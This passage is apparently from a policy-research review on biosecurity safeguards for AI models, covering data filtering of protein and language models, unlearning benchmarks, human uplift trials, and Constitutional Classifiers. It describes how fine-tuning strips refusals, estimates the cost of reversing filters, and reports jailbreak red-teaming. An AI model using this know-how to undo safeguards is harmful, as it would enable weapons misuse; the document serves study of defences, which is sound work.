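The team trained models with ESM-2's design from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences from a public database. They also trained on four filtered versions of the data, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest left out families of viruses that infect humans, only 0.11% of the sequences. The others left out viruses that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), all viruses (0.88%), and all viruses plus similar proteins from other organisms (4.77%). The team skipped the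 two narrowest filters at the largest size, which left 23 models in total. Every filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart with the same size, design and length of training.

The team compared the twins on three tasks:

- **Filling in a hidden amino acid.** The model gives a probability *p* to the correct one, and the error is the average of −log *p*.
- **Ranking mutations.** Each mutation's score is log *p*(new amino acid) − log *p*(original amino acid). The team compared the resulting order with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated.
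- **Predicting contacts.** A simple classifier uses the model's internal signals to pick out amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds.

The table shows how removing all viruses changed the results on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Error on hidden amino acids | Correlation for mutations | Precision for contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | No clear loss |
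| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | No clear loss |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

An increase of 0.173 means that the largest filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than its twin did. The mutation results are statistically significant only for the two largest models. The filter barely affected performance on non-viral proteins, where the error changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

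The filter's effect was very uneven across virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the extra error among families with enough test sequences. They also accounted for roughly half of the total fall in the mutation scores, although only six of the 31 viral tests involved them. They were the only family for which the team could be confident that the mutation score had fallen. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A developer that reported only the average would make the filter's protection look broader than it is.

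The team then trained the filtered models further on the viral sequences it had held back, and counted a model as recovered when it matched its unfiltered counterpart. Recovery was most expensive for the 3-billion-parameter model on the first task, which took 12–20 hours of H100 time and cost $47–79. By the usual estimate, this used less than 0.5% of the computation needed to pretrain the model. Smaller models cost less to recover. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the sequences, but most are already public.

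Comparison with the unfiltered twins also helped prevent a misreading of one experiment, in which the team gave the largest filtered model extra training on laboratory data from non-viral proteins only. The model's mutation score on viral proteins rose enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved when it received the same training. Measured against that improved twin, the filtered model's shortfall was 0.091, only about a fifth smaller than the original 0.116. A researcher with only the filtered weights would have seen the improvement and could easily have concluded that harmless training had undone most of the filter's effect.

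The study has its own limits. The team trained each model only once and ended training well before the point where the original ESM-2's training ended, while the filter's effect was still growing. ESM-2 is also weaker on viruses than other protein models, so it was easier for Evo 2 to match in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. The tasks also measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

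### What the experiment depended on

This work required ESM-2's published design and training settings, public databases of protein sequences and laboratory measurements, and time on the government-funded supercomputer Isambard. It did not require the released weights of a dangerous model. The team used Meta's released ESM-2 weights only to check that its own unfiltered models were realistic. On mutations, the unfiltered models' average correlation was at most 0.016 below that of Meta's models.

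Maiwald and colleagues kept their own weights, the filtered and withheld data, and the fine-tuning code private because the paper shows how few resources someone needs to reverse a filter. Other groups with enough computing power can repeat the experiment from the published description. But they can't examine these particular models the way Rosati and colleagues examined the *Deep Ignorance* models.

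The public data may also become harder to obtain. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created biological data. Most data would stay unrestricted. The strictest level would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Researchers would analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computing facility and could not take the weights of models trained on it out of the facility.

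Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls would make open release safer, because an attacker would lack the material for further training. The ESM-2 study gives this some support. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing some virus families from the training data had little effect on performance on the others, so a model seems to need data on a family to become good at it. But the controls would apply only to new data, so they would not stop anyone from using already public sequences to reverse the filtering in the ESM-2 study.

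### Genome models that few can retrain

Training an unfiltered twin becomes much more expensive as models grow. Pretraining Maiwald and colleagues' largest model cost about $19,000, based on their assumed chip price and efficiency and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. By the same method, an unfiltered twin of the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 would cost about $330,000, and a twin of the 40-billion-parameter version about $7.4 million. These figures leave out staff and failed runs, and the formula fits Evo 2's design only loosely. A national computing centre could probably afford the smaller twin, but few organisations would spend millions on the larger one for a single comparison.

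The Arc Institute released Evo 2's code and training data as well as its weights, so an outsider with enough money could at least attempt this.

An unfiltered Evo 2 would also be the kind of model its developers wanted to keep out of circulation. The Arc Institute or a government laboratory could train one in a secure facility and publish only the comparison. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer technique that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small set of weights, which the developer can delete before release. One training run produces a model with the capability and another without it. However, comparing these two models would test the new technique rather than data filtering.

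For now, outsiders must use the released weights to test Evo 2's safeguard, as Black and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did. Their evidence is weaker than a comparison between twin models, but it concerns a model that people can download. A rule against releasing such models would have prevented both studies unless the Arc Institute had granted access. The studies would also have been less urgent, because few outsiders could have retrained the model.

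## Must the models studied hold dangerous biological knowledge?

Wei and colleagues tested the data filter on Evo 2 even though they thought the model too limited to pose a real-world threat. Much safeguard research likewise uses models that are not dangerous. Researchers developing a method for removing knowledge need a model that has some knowledge to remove, but knowledge of a harmless subject may be enough. If they want to measure how dangerous a model is, however, they have to test the dangerous ability itself or something very close to it.

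### Removing harmless or nearly harmless knowledge

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge from models uses proxy knowledge, which is close to the hazardous kind but can be published. Li and colleagues built the WMDP benchmark around three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The highest is instructions for making a weapon. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, expert virology, because a model that loses this knowledge should also lose the more dangerous knowledge that depends on it. The team looked for topics that are prerequisites for a hazardous subject, closely related to one, or a component of one.

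A low score on WMDP suggests that a model could give little help with a weapon. A high score doesn't show that the model could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. Li and colleagues make both points. WMDP is therefore better for checking whether a method has removed knowledge than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

Researchers took some precautions even at the middle level. Anyone can download the questions, but researchers must register to get the biology papers that unlearning methods train on. O'Brien and colleagues used those papers to build their filter, and they released their models and code but not their dataset of filtered pretraining text.

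A model needs only enough proxy knowledge for its loss to show. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until they reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, then spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments. The models are weaker than other open models of similar size, but they were strong enough for the purpose. On a cleaned set of 868 questions, the strong filter lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4%. A score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of

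√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is about 1.7 points for the unfiltered model. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.3 points, so the filter's effect was roughly three times as large as chance variation. A model that knew much less biology would have left a gap too small to measure.

Some unlearning benchmarks contain no biology. TOFU, from 2024, trains a model on facts about 200 invented authors, and researchers then try to remove some of those facts. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned the facts anywhere else. MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and the text of the Harry Potter books.

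Li and colleagues also prepared harmless exercises, in which a method must remove economics, law or physics from a model and leave related subjects intact. They tried CUT, their first unlearning method, on Zephyr-7B. Its law score fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but its jurisprudence score, which was supposed to hold, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. CUT did better with physics, where the score fell from 38.8% to 22.2% and the score in related mathematics fell by only about one point. When the target was hazardous biology, CUT had also destroyed knowledge of introductory virology, so the law exercise reproduced an important side effect without any hazardous text.

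Harmless stand-ins are less reliable for judging whether an unlearning method can remove a whole science. A model learns about an invented author from a handful of sentences during brief fine-tuning, but it learns virology from many documents during pretraining. Li and colleagues noted that earlier methods mostly erased particular facts or samples, and that nobody had shown they could remove a field of scientific knowledge. A method that succeeds on TOFU therefore still needs to be tested on a benchmark like WMDP.

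### Objections to the proxies

A model can score well on WMDP without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score only four points below the level at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped training. But the difference between their filtered and unfiltered models remained on the cleaned questions and the completion test, which remove many such shortcuts.

Newer tests make guessing harder. Several from SecureBio present four to ten statements and give credit only if the model picks exactly the correct ones. If at least one statement is correct, four statements allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time. With ten statements, the chance is about 0.1%. Another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, requires written answers, which graders compare with an expert's marking guide. For Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),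 three open-weight models graded the answers by voting.

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker et al., 2024) raises a broader objection. Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to the questions in popular benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP. Some information that models had supposedly forgotten became accessible again, and some models had lost more of their other knowledge than the original scores suggested. This is a serious problem for ranking methods by benchmark score. But it affects TOFU's questions about invented authors as much as WMDP's questions about virology, so the tests need improving, and training on more dangerous text would not help.

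The remaining objection is that proxy scores may be a poor measure of real harm. Li and colleagues' results on their private set of sensitive questions support using the public questions as a substitute. But both sets are multiple-choice, and the team concedes that such tests can't show whether a model would give someone useful and timely help to carry out an attack. Testing that requires a more capable model and, usually, people to use it.

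### Tests of what a model knows

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of evaluating misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming, and human uplift trials. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, usually by comparing the model with ordinary internet search.

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known automated test in this field. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original 2025 study did better than 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

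The test requires only prompts, so it works equally well on open and closed models. Reflection AI, an American company, gave 13 open-weight models the 107 questions that don't need images from a version of the test released in July 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 55.5% and the company's own Beam 52%, while human experts had scored 21.1%. Inkling's developer had published only a conclusion about its biology tests. Outsiders know Inkling's score because another company could download the model. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the median expert had scored below 31%.

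Judging by test scores, the best open models of late 2026 are no longer weak in virology. Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially change the threat compared with similar open models. The company also cautions that the virology score doesn't measure whether a user would do better in a laboratory. A high score is a reason to investigate how much a novice could do with the model's answers.

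### Planning an attack

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants posed as attackers and tried to learn how to obtain and release a pandemic influenza virus. They put openly malicious prompts to the original open-weight Llama 2 70B and to a version altered to stop it refusing. The original usually refused, while the altered model gave some participants nearly all the key information the organisers thought an attacker would need to obtain the virus.

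The organisers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards. The experiment can't support such a general claim. It compared two versions of one model, so it measured the effect of removing refusals. Without a group that used only a search engine, it couldn't show how much the altered model added to what participants could have found without it. Several of the organisers, including Gopal and Helm-Burger, later helped create WMDP.

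A RAND Corporation study published in January 2024 included that missing comparison. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its models dated from summer 2023.

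*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning trial at Amazon, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Some planned with only the internet, some with an unreleased Amazon model, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

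Amazon counted uplift as material only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scale. The gain had to meet both conditions both for people who wrote a plan from scratch with the model and for people who used it to improve their own earlier plan. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Biology did not, although experts rated the instructions in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level.

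The rule reduces false alarms, but a result of "no material uplift" can include a real gain of 5% of the scale, or one that appeared in only one of the two comparisons. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the experts had to estimate whether they would work. Outsiders can't repeat the trial because Amazon tested its own unreleased and unnamed model.

### Solving problems on a screen and at the bench

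Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift when novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked for up to 13 hours on longer tasks, either with models or with only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

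The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the participants didn't get the most from them. The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered all the written questions. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Most of the tasks were existing AI benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so the study shows that novices can reproduce much of a model's benchmark performance, but not that they can use the answers in a laboratory.

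In two studies, novices worked in real laboratories on tasks that had to be harmless but still require relevant skills. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who could use an AI model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The sample was too small to establish an effect, and experts helped participants who got stuck. The researchers treated the study as a pilot and concluded that a good test task must above all be safe, but also hard enough that few people can complete it without a model.

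*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. But people with models got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

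This trial is the best evidence that benchmark scores overstate what novices can do in practice, but it doesn't show that models are useless to them. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had just four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better.

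The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues together as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is the most natural reading, but both trials used models from 2025, so neither result can safely be applied to the stronger models available now.

### Who used open weights

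The human studies and Reflection AI's automated tests differed in the models they used and the access they had.

| Study | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, original and altered | Open weights |
| RAND | GPT-4, according to Gupta and colleagues | Closed |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 | Closed, through ChatGPT |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Closed, with safety classifiers off |
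| Zhang and colleagues | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Closed, with safeguards on |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased Amazon model | Closed, tested by the developer |
| Reflection AI | Beam and 12 other models | Open weights |

All the large human trials used closed models, with good reason. Hong and colleagues, for example, chose models for their scores on biology benchmarks in mid-2025. Participants only had to type questions and read answers, so nobody needed the weights.

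The safeguards were a complication, because a trial that leaves them on may measure them as well as the model's abilities. However, 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. Testers can avoid the problem by using a helpful-only model, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends for estimating the upper limit of a model's abilities. The developer of a closed model has to agree to supply a helpful-only version, but organisers can remove an open model's refusals themselves, and another team can repeat the trial on exactly the same model years later.

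### Where a weak model is not enough

Most research on removing knowledge from models can use an open model too weak to be dangerous. Researchers need the weights to test whether a method works, what else the model loses and whether retraining brings the knowledge back, but the knowledge they remove can be a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Measuring danger, by contrast, requires a highly capable model, but researchers usually only need to be able to send it prompts.

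Researchers can't use a weak model to show that a safeguard reduces harm and not just test scores. They would need a model that gives people material uplift, and would then have to repeat the trial with the safeguard in place. Amazon came closest to doing this, in the radiological scenario. After finding uplift, it gave the model further safety training and updated its content filter, and it found no material uplift in a second round of tests. It couldn't have done the same for biology, where it had found no material uplift in the first place.

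Tests on weak models also reveal little about safeguards against skills, as opposed to facts. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to work as chatbots or agents, so they couldn't test whether filtering would stop a model from carrying out a long task with software tools. Current open models can do such tasks. In one of Reflection AI's tests, on planning how to assemble a stretch of DNA from shorter pieces, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. Researchers could use these models to study unlearning or refusal training aimed at such skills, but to study data filtering they would have to train models of similar ability from scratch.

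## Do findings on small open models hold for frontier systems?

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as a *Deep Ignorance* model. For a filtering result to hold at that size, removing documents on a subject from the training data must still lower the model's ability in that subject, the loss must be large enough to matter, and restoring the ability must cost an attacker more than a trivial sum. One of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, filtering might greatly reduce a very large model's ability, but someone could still restore it for a few thousand dollars.

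### Filtering has a larger effect in larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They compared removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, with removing only the medical words and phrases within them.

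They measured the effect as a slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing power *C* predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, *c*. Then

slowdown = *C* / *c*

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for removing individual tokens. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The 7,000 figure is loose because it apparently depends on extending the trend below the smallest model. By the usual estimates, the computing power used to train the models spans less than a 1,000-fold range. But the largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

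Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They compared filtering with GRAM, a method that confines knowledge of each sensitive subject to small removable modules, one in each layer. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can later delete those modules to remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

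The team trained models at seven sizes, starting at 50 million parameters. At every size, deleting modules had about the same effect as filtering, and for both methods the gap between the altered model and one trained on everything widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement depends on reading about the subject itself. If this explanation is right, the trend should continue well beyond 5 billion parameters.

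The evidence has gaps. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. Their scaling comparison removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language but kept virology, so it does not test the removal of biology. To test resistance to tampering, they used the same small attack of about half a million tokens on models of every size. The larger models recovered less of the removed knowledge, but the attack was also smaller relative to their training data.

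Even though the gap widens, Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post on the work that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones. The ESM-2 study, which compared filtered protein models with unfiltered counterparts, shows the same pattern. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, in those trained without viral data. The concern for misuse is the ability that remains, which may be greater in a large filtered model than in a small unfiltered one.

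### How the cost of undoing a filter might grow

A simple formula shows what is at stake in the cost of tampering:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N* / *N*₀)ᵏ

*C*₀ is the computing power needed to undo the safeguard on a tested model with *N*₀ parameters, and *C* is the computing power needed for a model with *N* parameters. The exponent *k* describes how fast this amount rises with model size. Training on one token takes computing power roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so *k* = 1 means that an attacker needs the same amount of text for a model of any size.

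The table takes $200, the upper estimate for the attack on *Deep Ignorance*, as the cost for a model with 7 billion parameters, and applies the formula to a model with 700 billion.

| *k* | Text the attacker needs, compared with the 7-billion-parameter model | Cost at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One-tenth as much | $2,000 |
| 1 | The same amount | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | Ten times as much | $200,000 |

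Starting from the lower estimate of $50 would divide every cost by four, and both starting figures are too low for a complete reversal.

The best available data for estimating *k* come from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team measured how much computing it took to bring a filtered model level with its unfiltered twin at predicting hidden amino acids. Because they checked progress only at intervals, each result is a range, in exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ operations):

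- 150 million parameters: 0.29–0.44
- 650 million parameters: 4.1–4.6
- 3 billion parameters: 14–24

For any two sizes,

*k* = log(*C*₂ / *C*₁) / log(*N*₂ / *N*₁)

From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the model grew 4.3 times and the cost rose between 9.3 times (4.1/0.44) and 15.9 times (4.6/0.29), which puts the exponent *k* between 1.5 and 1.9. From 650 million to 3 billion, the same calculation gives 0.7 to 1.2. If *k* stayed in this second range up to a language model with 700 billion parameters, restoring it would cost about $5,000 to $50,000.

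It is unclear whether *k* really falls as models grow. On the mutation task, going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters gives 0.9 to 1.6, with no clear sign of a decline. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from less text. The larger models improved more with each step of further training, but they had a wider gap to close.

For language models, the evidence is less precise. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues say their own result contradicts this, but the conflict is partly due to measurement. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so pretraining computation grew roughly with the square of model size, and a falling share implies only that *k* was below 2. The protein models all trained on the same amount of data. In both studies, the total computation needed for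 tampering could have risen with model size.

Rathi and Radford's comparison with unlearning is more useful to a developer choosing a safeguard. They used RMU, an unlearning method, to remove medical knowledge from unfiltered models. As model size increased, RMU's resistance to further training weakened faster than filtering's. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering, the kind used for *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as much. So the evidence that filtering outlasts unlearning extends across model sizes, but how large the advantage is depends heavily on how the developer filters.

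### Why protein models are a weak guide to language models

The protein filter is more complete than any filter for ordinary text because it could rely on database labels. A language model can also learn about a pathogen from textbooks, news reports and papers on related organisms, whereas the protein models needed data on each virus family. Both differences could make a text filter easier to undo than a protein filter.

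The definition of recovery matters even more. The protein study measured how much training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered twin, which itself improves with size. An attacker only needs enough ability for a particular task, and that requirement stays the same as the model grows. Since a larger filtered model starts with more ability and learns faster, the training needed to reach a fixed level could rise much more slowly than the training needed to match the twin, or even fall. This seriously limits how well any of these estimates can predict danger.

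The dollar figures have other problems. The largest open models are often mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a formula based on the total would overstate the computing cost. But these models don't fit on one or two chips, so an attacker needs the skill to train across many machines. Computing also gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, a $20,000 attack costs about $7,300 after three years, even without better training methods.

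The cost at 700 billion parameters would reach $1 million only if *k* were about 1.85, which is near the highest values the protein study found. On present evidence, the cost of the computing needed to reverse a filter on a very large model might deter an individual, but probably not an organisation that can also pay for laboratory work. Data and expertise may be larger obstacles, but the scaling studies measured neither.

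### How a larger model might get round a filter

A more capable model may need less text to learn a subject, so the few passages a filter misses could be enough to teach it. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering for this reason. One possible remedy is to filter more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works well if the developer sets it to remove more text and trains the model for long enough. Another possible remedy is GRAM, which Roland and colleagues compared with filtering in 800-million-parameter models when half the training data had no subject labels. On the removed subjects, the filtered models still did as well as a full-data model 85% of the way through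 its training, while the GRAM models did as well as one 60% of the way through.

A model might also work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate facts in their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that a filter had rightly approved. The scaling studies give some evidence against this, because the filtered models did not catch up with their unfiltered twins, as they would have if they had reconstructed the missing subject well. But those models had at most 5 billion parameters, and the studies mostly measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could reason their way to an answer over many steps.

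Supplying the missing documents in the prompt, which already worked on the *Deep Ignorance* models, is even easier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, can take in a million tokens at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, enough for dozens of scientific papers. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one commenter defends removal, arguing that a model that must read millions of tokens of virology needs more computing than one that already knows it. This is a fair argument that removal doesn't harm security, but the extra computing may cost an attacker very little.

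O'Brien has acknowledged that his 2025 work relied too much on the chatbots of the time and did not anticipate agents. A model that can find papers, compare them and plan the next step is useful in ways a small text predictor isn't. Training more small models would not have revealed the mistake, because none of them could do this work. Roland and colleagues also don't know how their method would interact with the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

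### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 provides a rare test of filtering near the frontier. The company announced that it had removed cyberattack-related material from training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without the cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

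| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The filter's effect was in the same direction as in small open models, but it was small. Without the filter, the score would have risen 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and the filter prevented 9.5 points of that rise, about one-sixth. The test may understate the effect, because scores near 100% leave little room for differences. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still highly capable.

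The filter did better by Moonshot's own standard. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model by about five points on this test, and with it, K3.1 Pro scored about five points lower. A regulator would count that as a success if the only question were whether a release adds to the danger from existing open models, but not if the question were whether the model is dangerous.

The result is weaker evidence about filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, whose pretraining was already complete. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages: mid-training, which uses selected text after the main pretraining, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Whatever K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights.

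Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, and a model that gets better at understanding and changing software will probably get better at attacking it. Some biological knowledge is easier to separate. A fact about a rare virus may appear only in specialist papers, and a model that never reads them can't deduce it from chemistry. Other biological abilities, such as finding out why an experiment failed, look more like hacking because they depend partly on general scientific reasoning, which no developer wants to remove. The Kimi result therefore gives reason to doubt filters meant to remove skills, especially late in training, but little reason to doubt that early filtering can keep specialist facts out of a large model.

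The scores come from Moonshot's private test, and outsiders would need the version without the cuts to repeat the comparison.

### Which findings have been checked at larger sizes

Findings about refusal have the best support, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiments on a finished model. Findings about filtering have the least support.

| Finding | Evidence from larger open models | Evidence from closed models |
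|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning removes refusals | Holds for Llama 2 70B and gpt-oss-120b | Holds for GPT-4 |
| One direction largely controls refusal | Holds for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Probes can flag risky conversations | Holds for Llama 3.3 70B | Google has built probes for Gemini |
| Retraining restores unlearned knowledge | Most tests use 7–8 billion parameters | Needs further training of an unlearned model |
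| Filtering lowers biology scores | No clear effect in gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic reports a success |

For the last row, Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that filtering is highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That supports the direction of the *Deep Ignorance* result, and OpenAI's inconclusive result with gpt-oss doesn't overturn it. None of these company results shows how the effort needed to reverse a filter changes as models approach the frontier.

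Closed laboratories have nevertheless contributed to the public scaling research. Rathi works at Anthropic, as do two members of the team of Roland and colleagues. Anthropic also supplied computing for that team's scaling runs. Both teams trained small models on public data. Rathi and Radford used interpretability tools built for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 to label medical words. Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models when the team published the work in July 2026.

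Moonshot's comparison suggests a cheaper way to test some filters on large models. When a filter affects only the later stages of training, the developer can train the filtered and unfiltered versions from the same pretrained model and pay for pretraining only once. Outsiders could do the same with Olmo 3, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints and training data. They could continue training from one checkpoint with and without data on a chosen subject, then measure the gap between the two models and how hard it is to close. The filter would not affect what the model had learned before the checkpoint, so testing a filter on all of pretraining would still require two full training runs.

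## What have closed laboratories achieved without releasing weights?

Anthropic developed one of the most heavily tested defences against AI misuse for its closed Claude models. Its Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, screen prompts and answers and stop the exchange if it turns to weapons. Four months later, the company was using them in a commercial product to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic did this without releasing any weights, which is the strongest evidence that closed laboratories can advance biological safeguards.

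### From a written list to a filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They were less concerned about a single leaked answer because they assumed that a novice would need reliable, detailed help with many steps.

The team began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. A list for chemistry might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted substances. A helpful-only model then wrote examples of both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless questions written by contractors, so that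 the classifiers would not block too many harmless requests.

With this material they fine-tuned two language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is still writing it, and after each token it estimates

p(*t*) = probability that the complete answer is harmful, given its first *t* tokens

If p(*t*) rises above a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more innocent users. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list, generate fresh examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

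### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known figures don't all come from the same one. One system was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400), for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a strategy that made Claude answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. Several of the higher scores came from long, rambling answers that happened to match the grader's checklist, so the scores may overstate what attackers learned.

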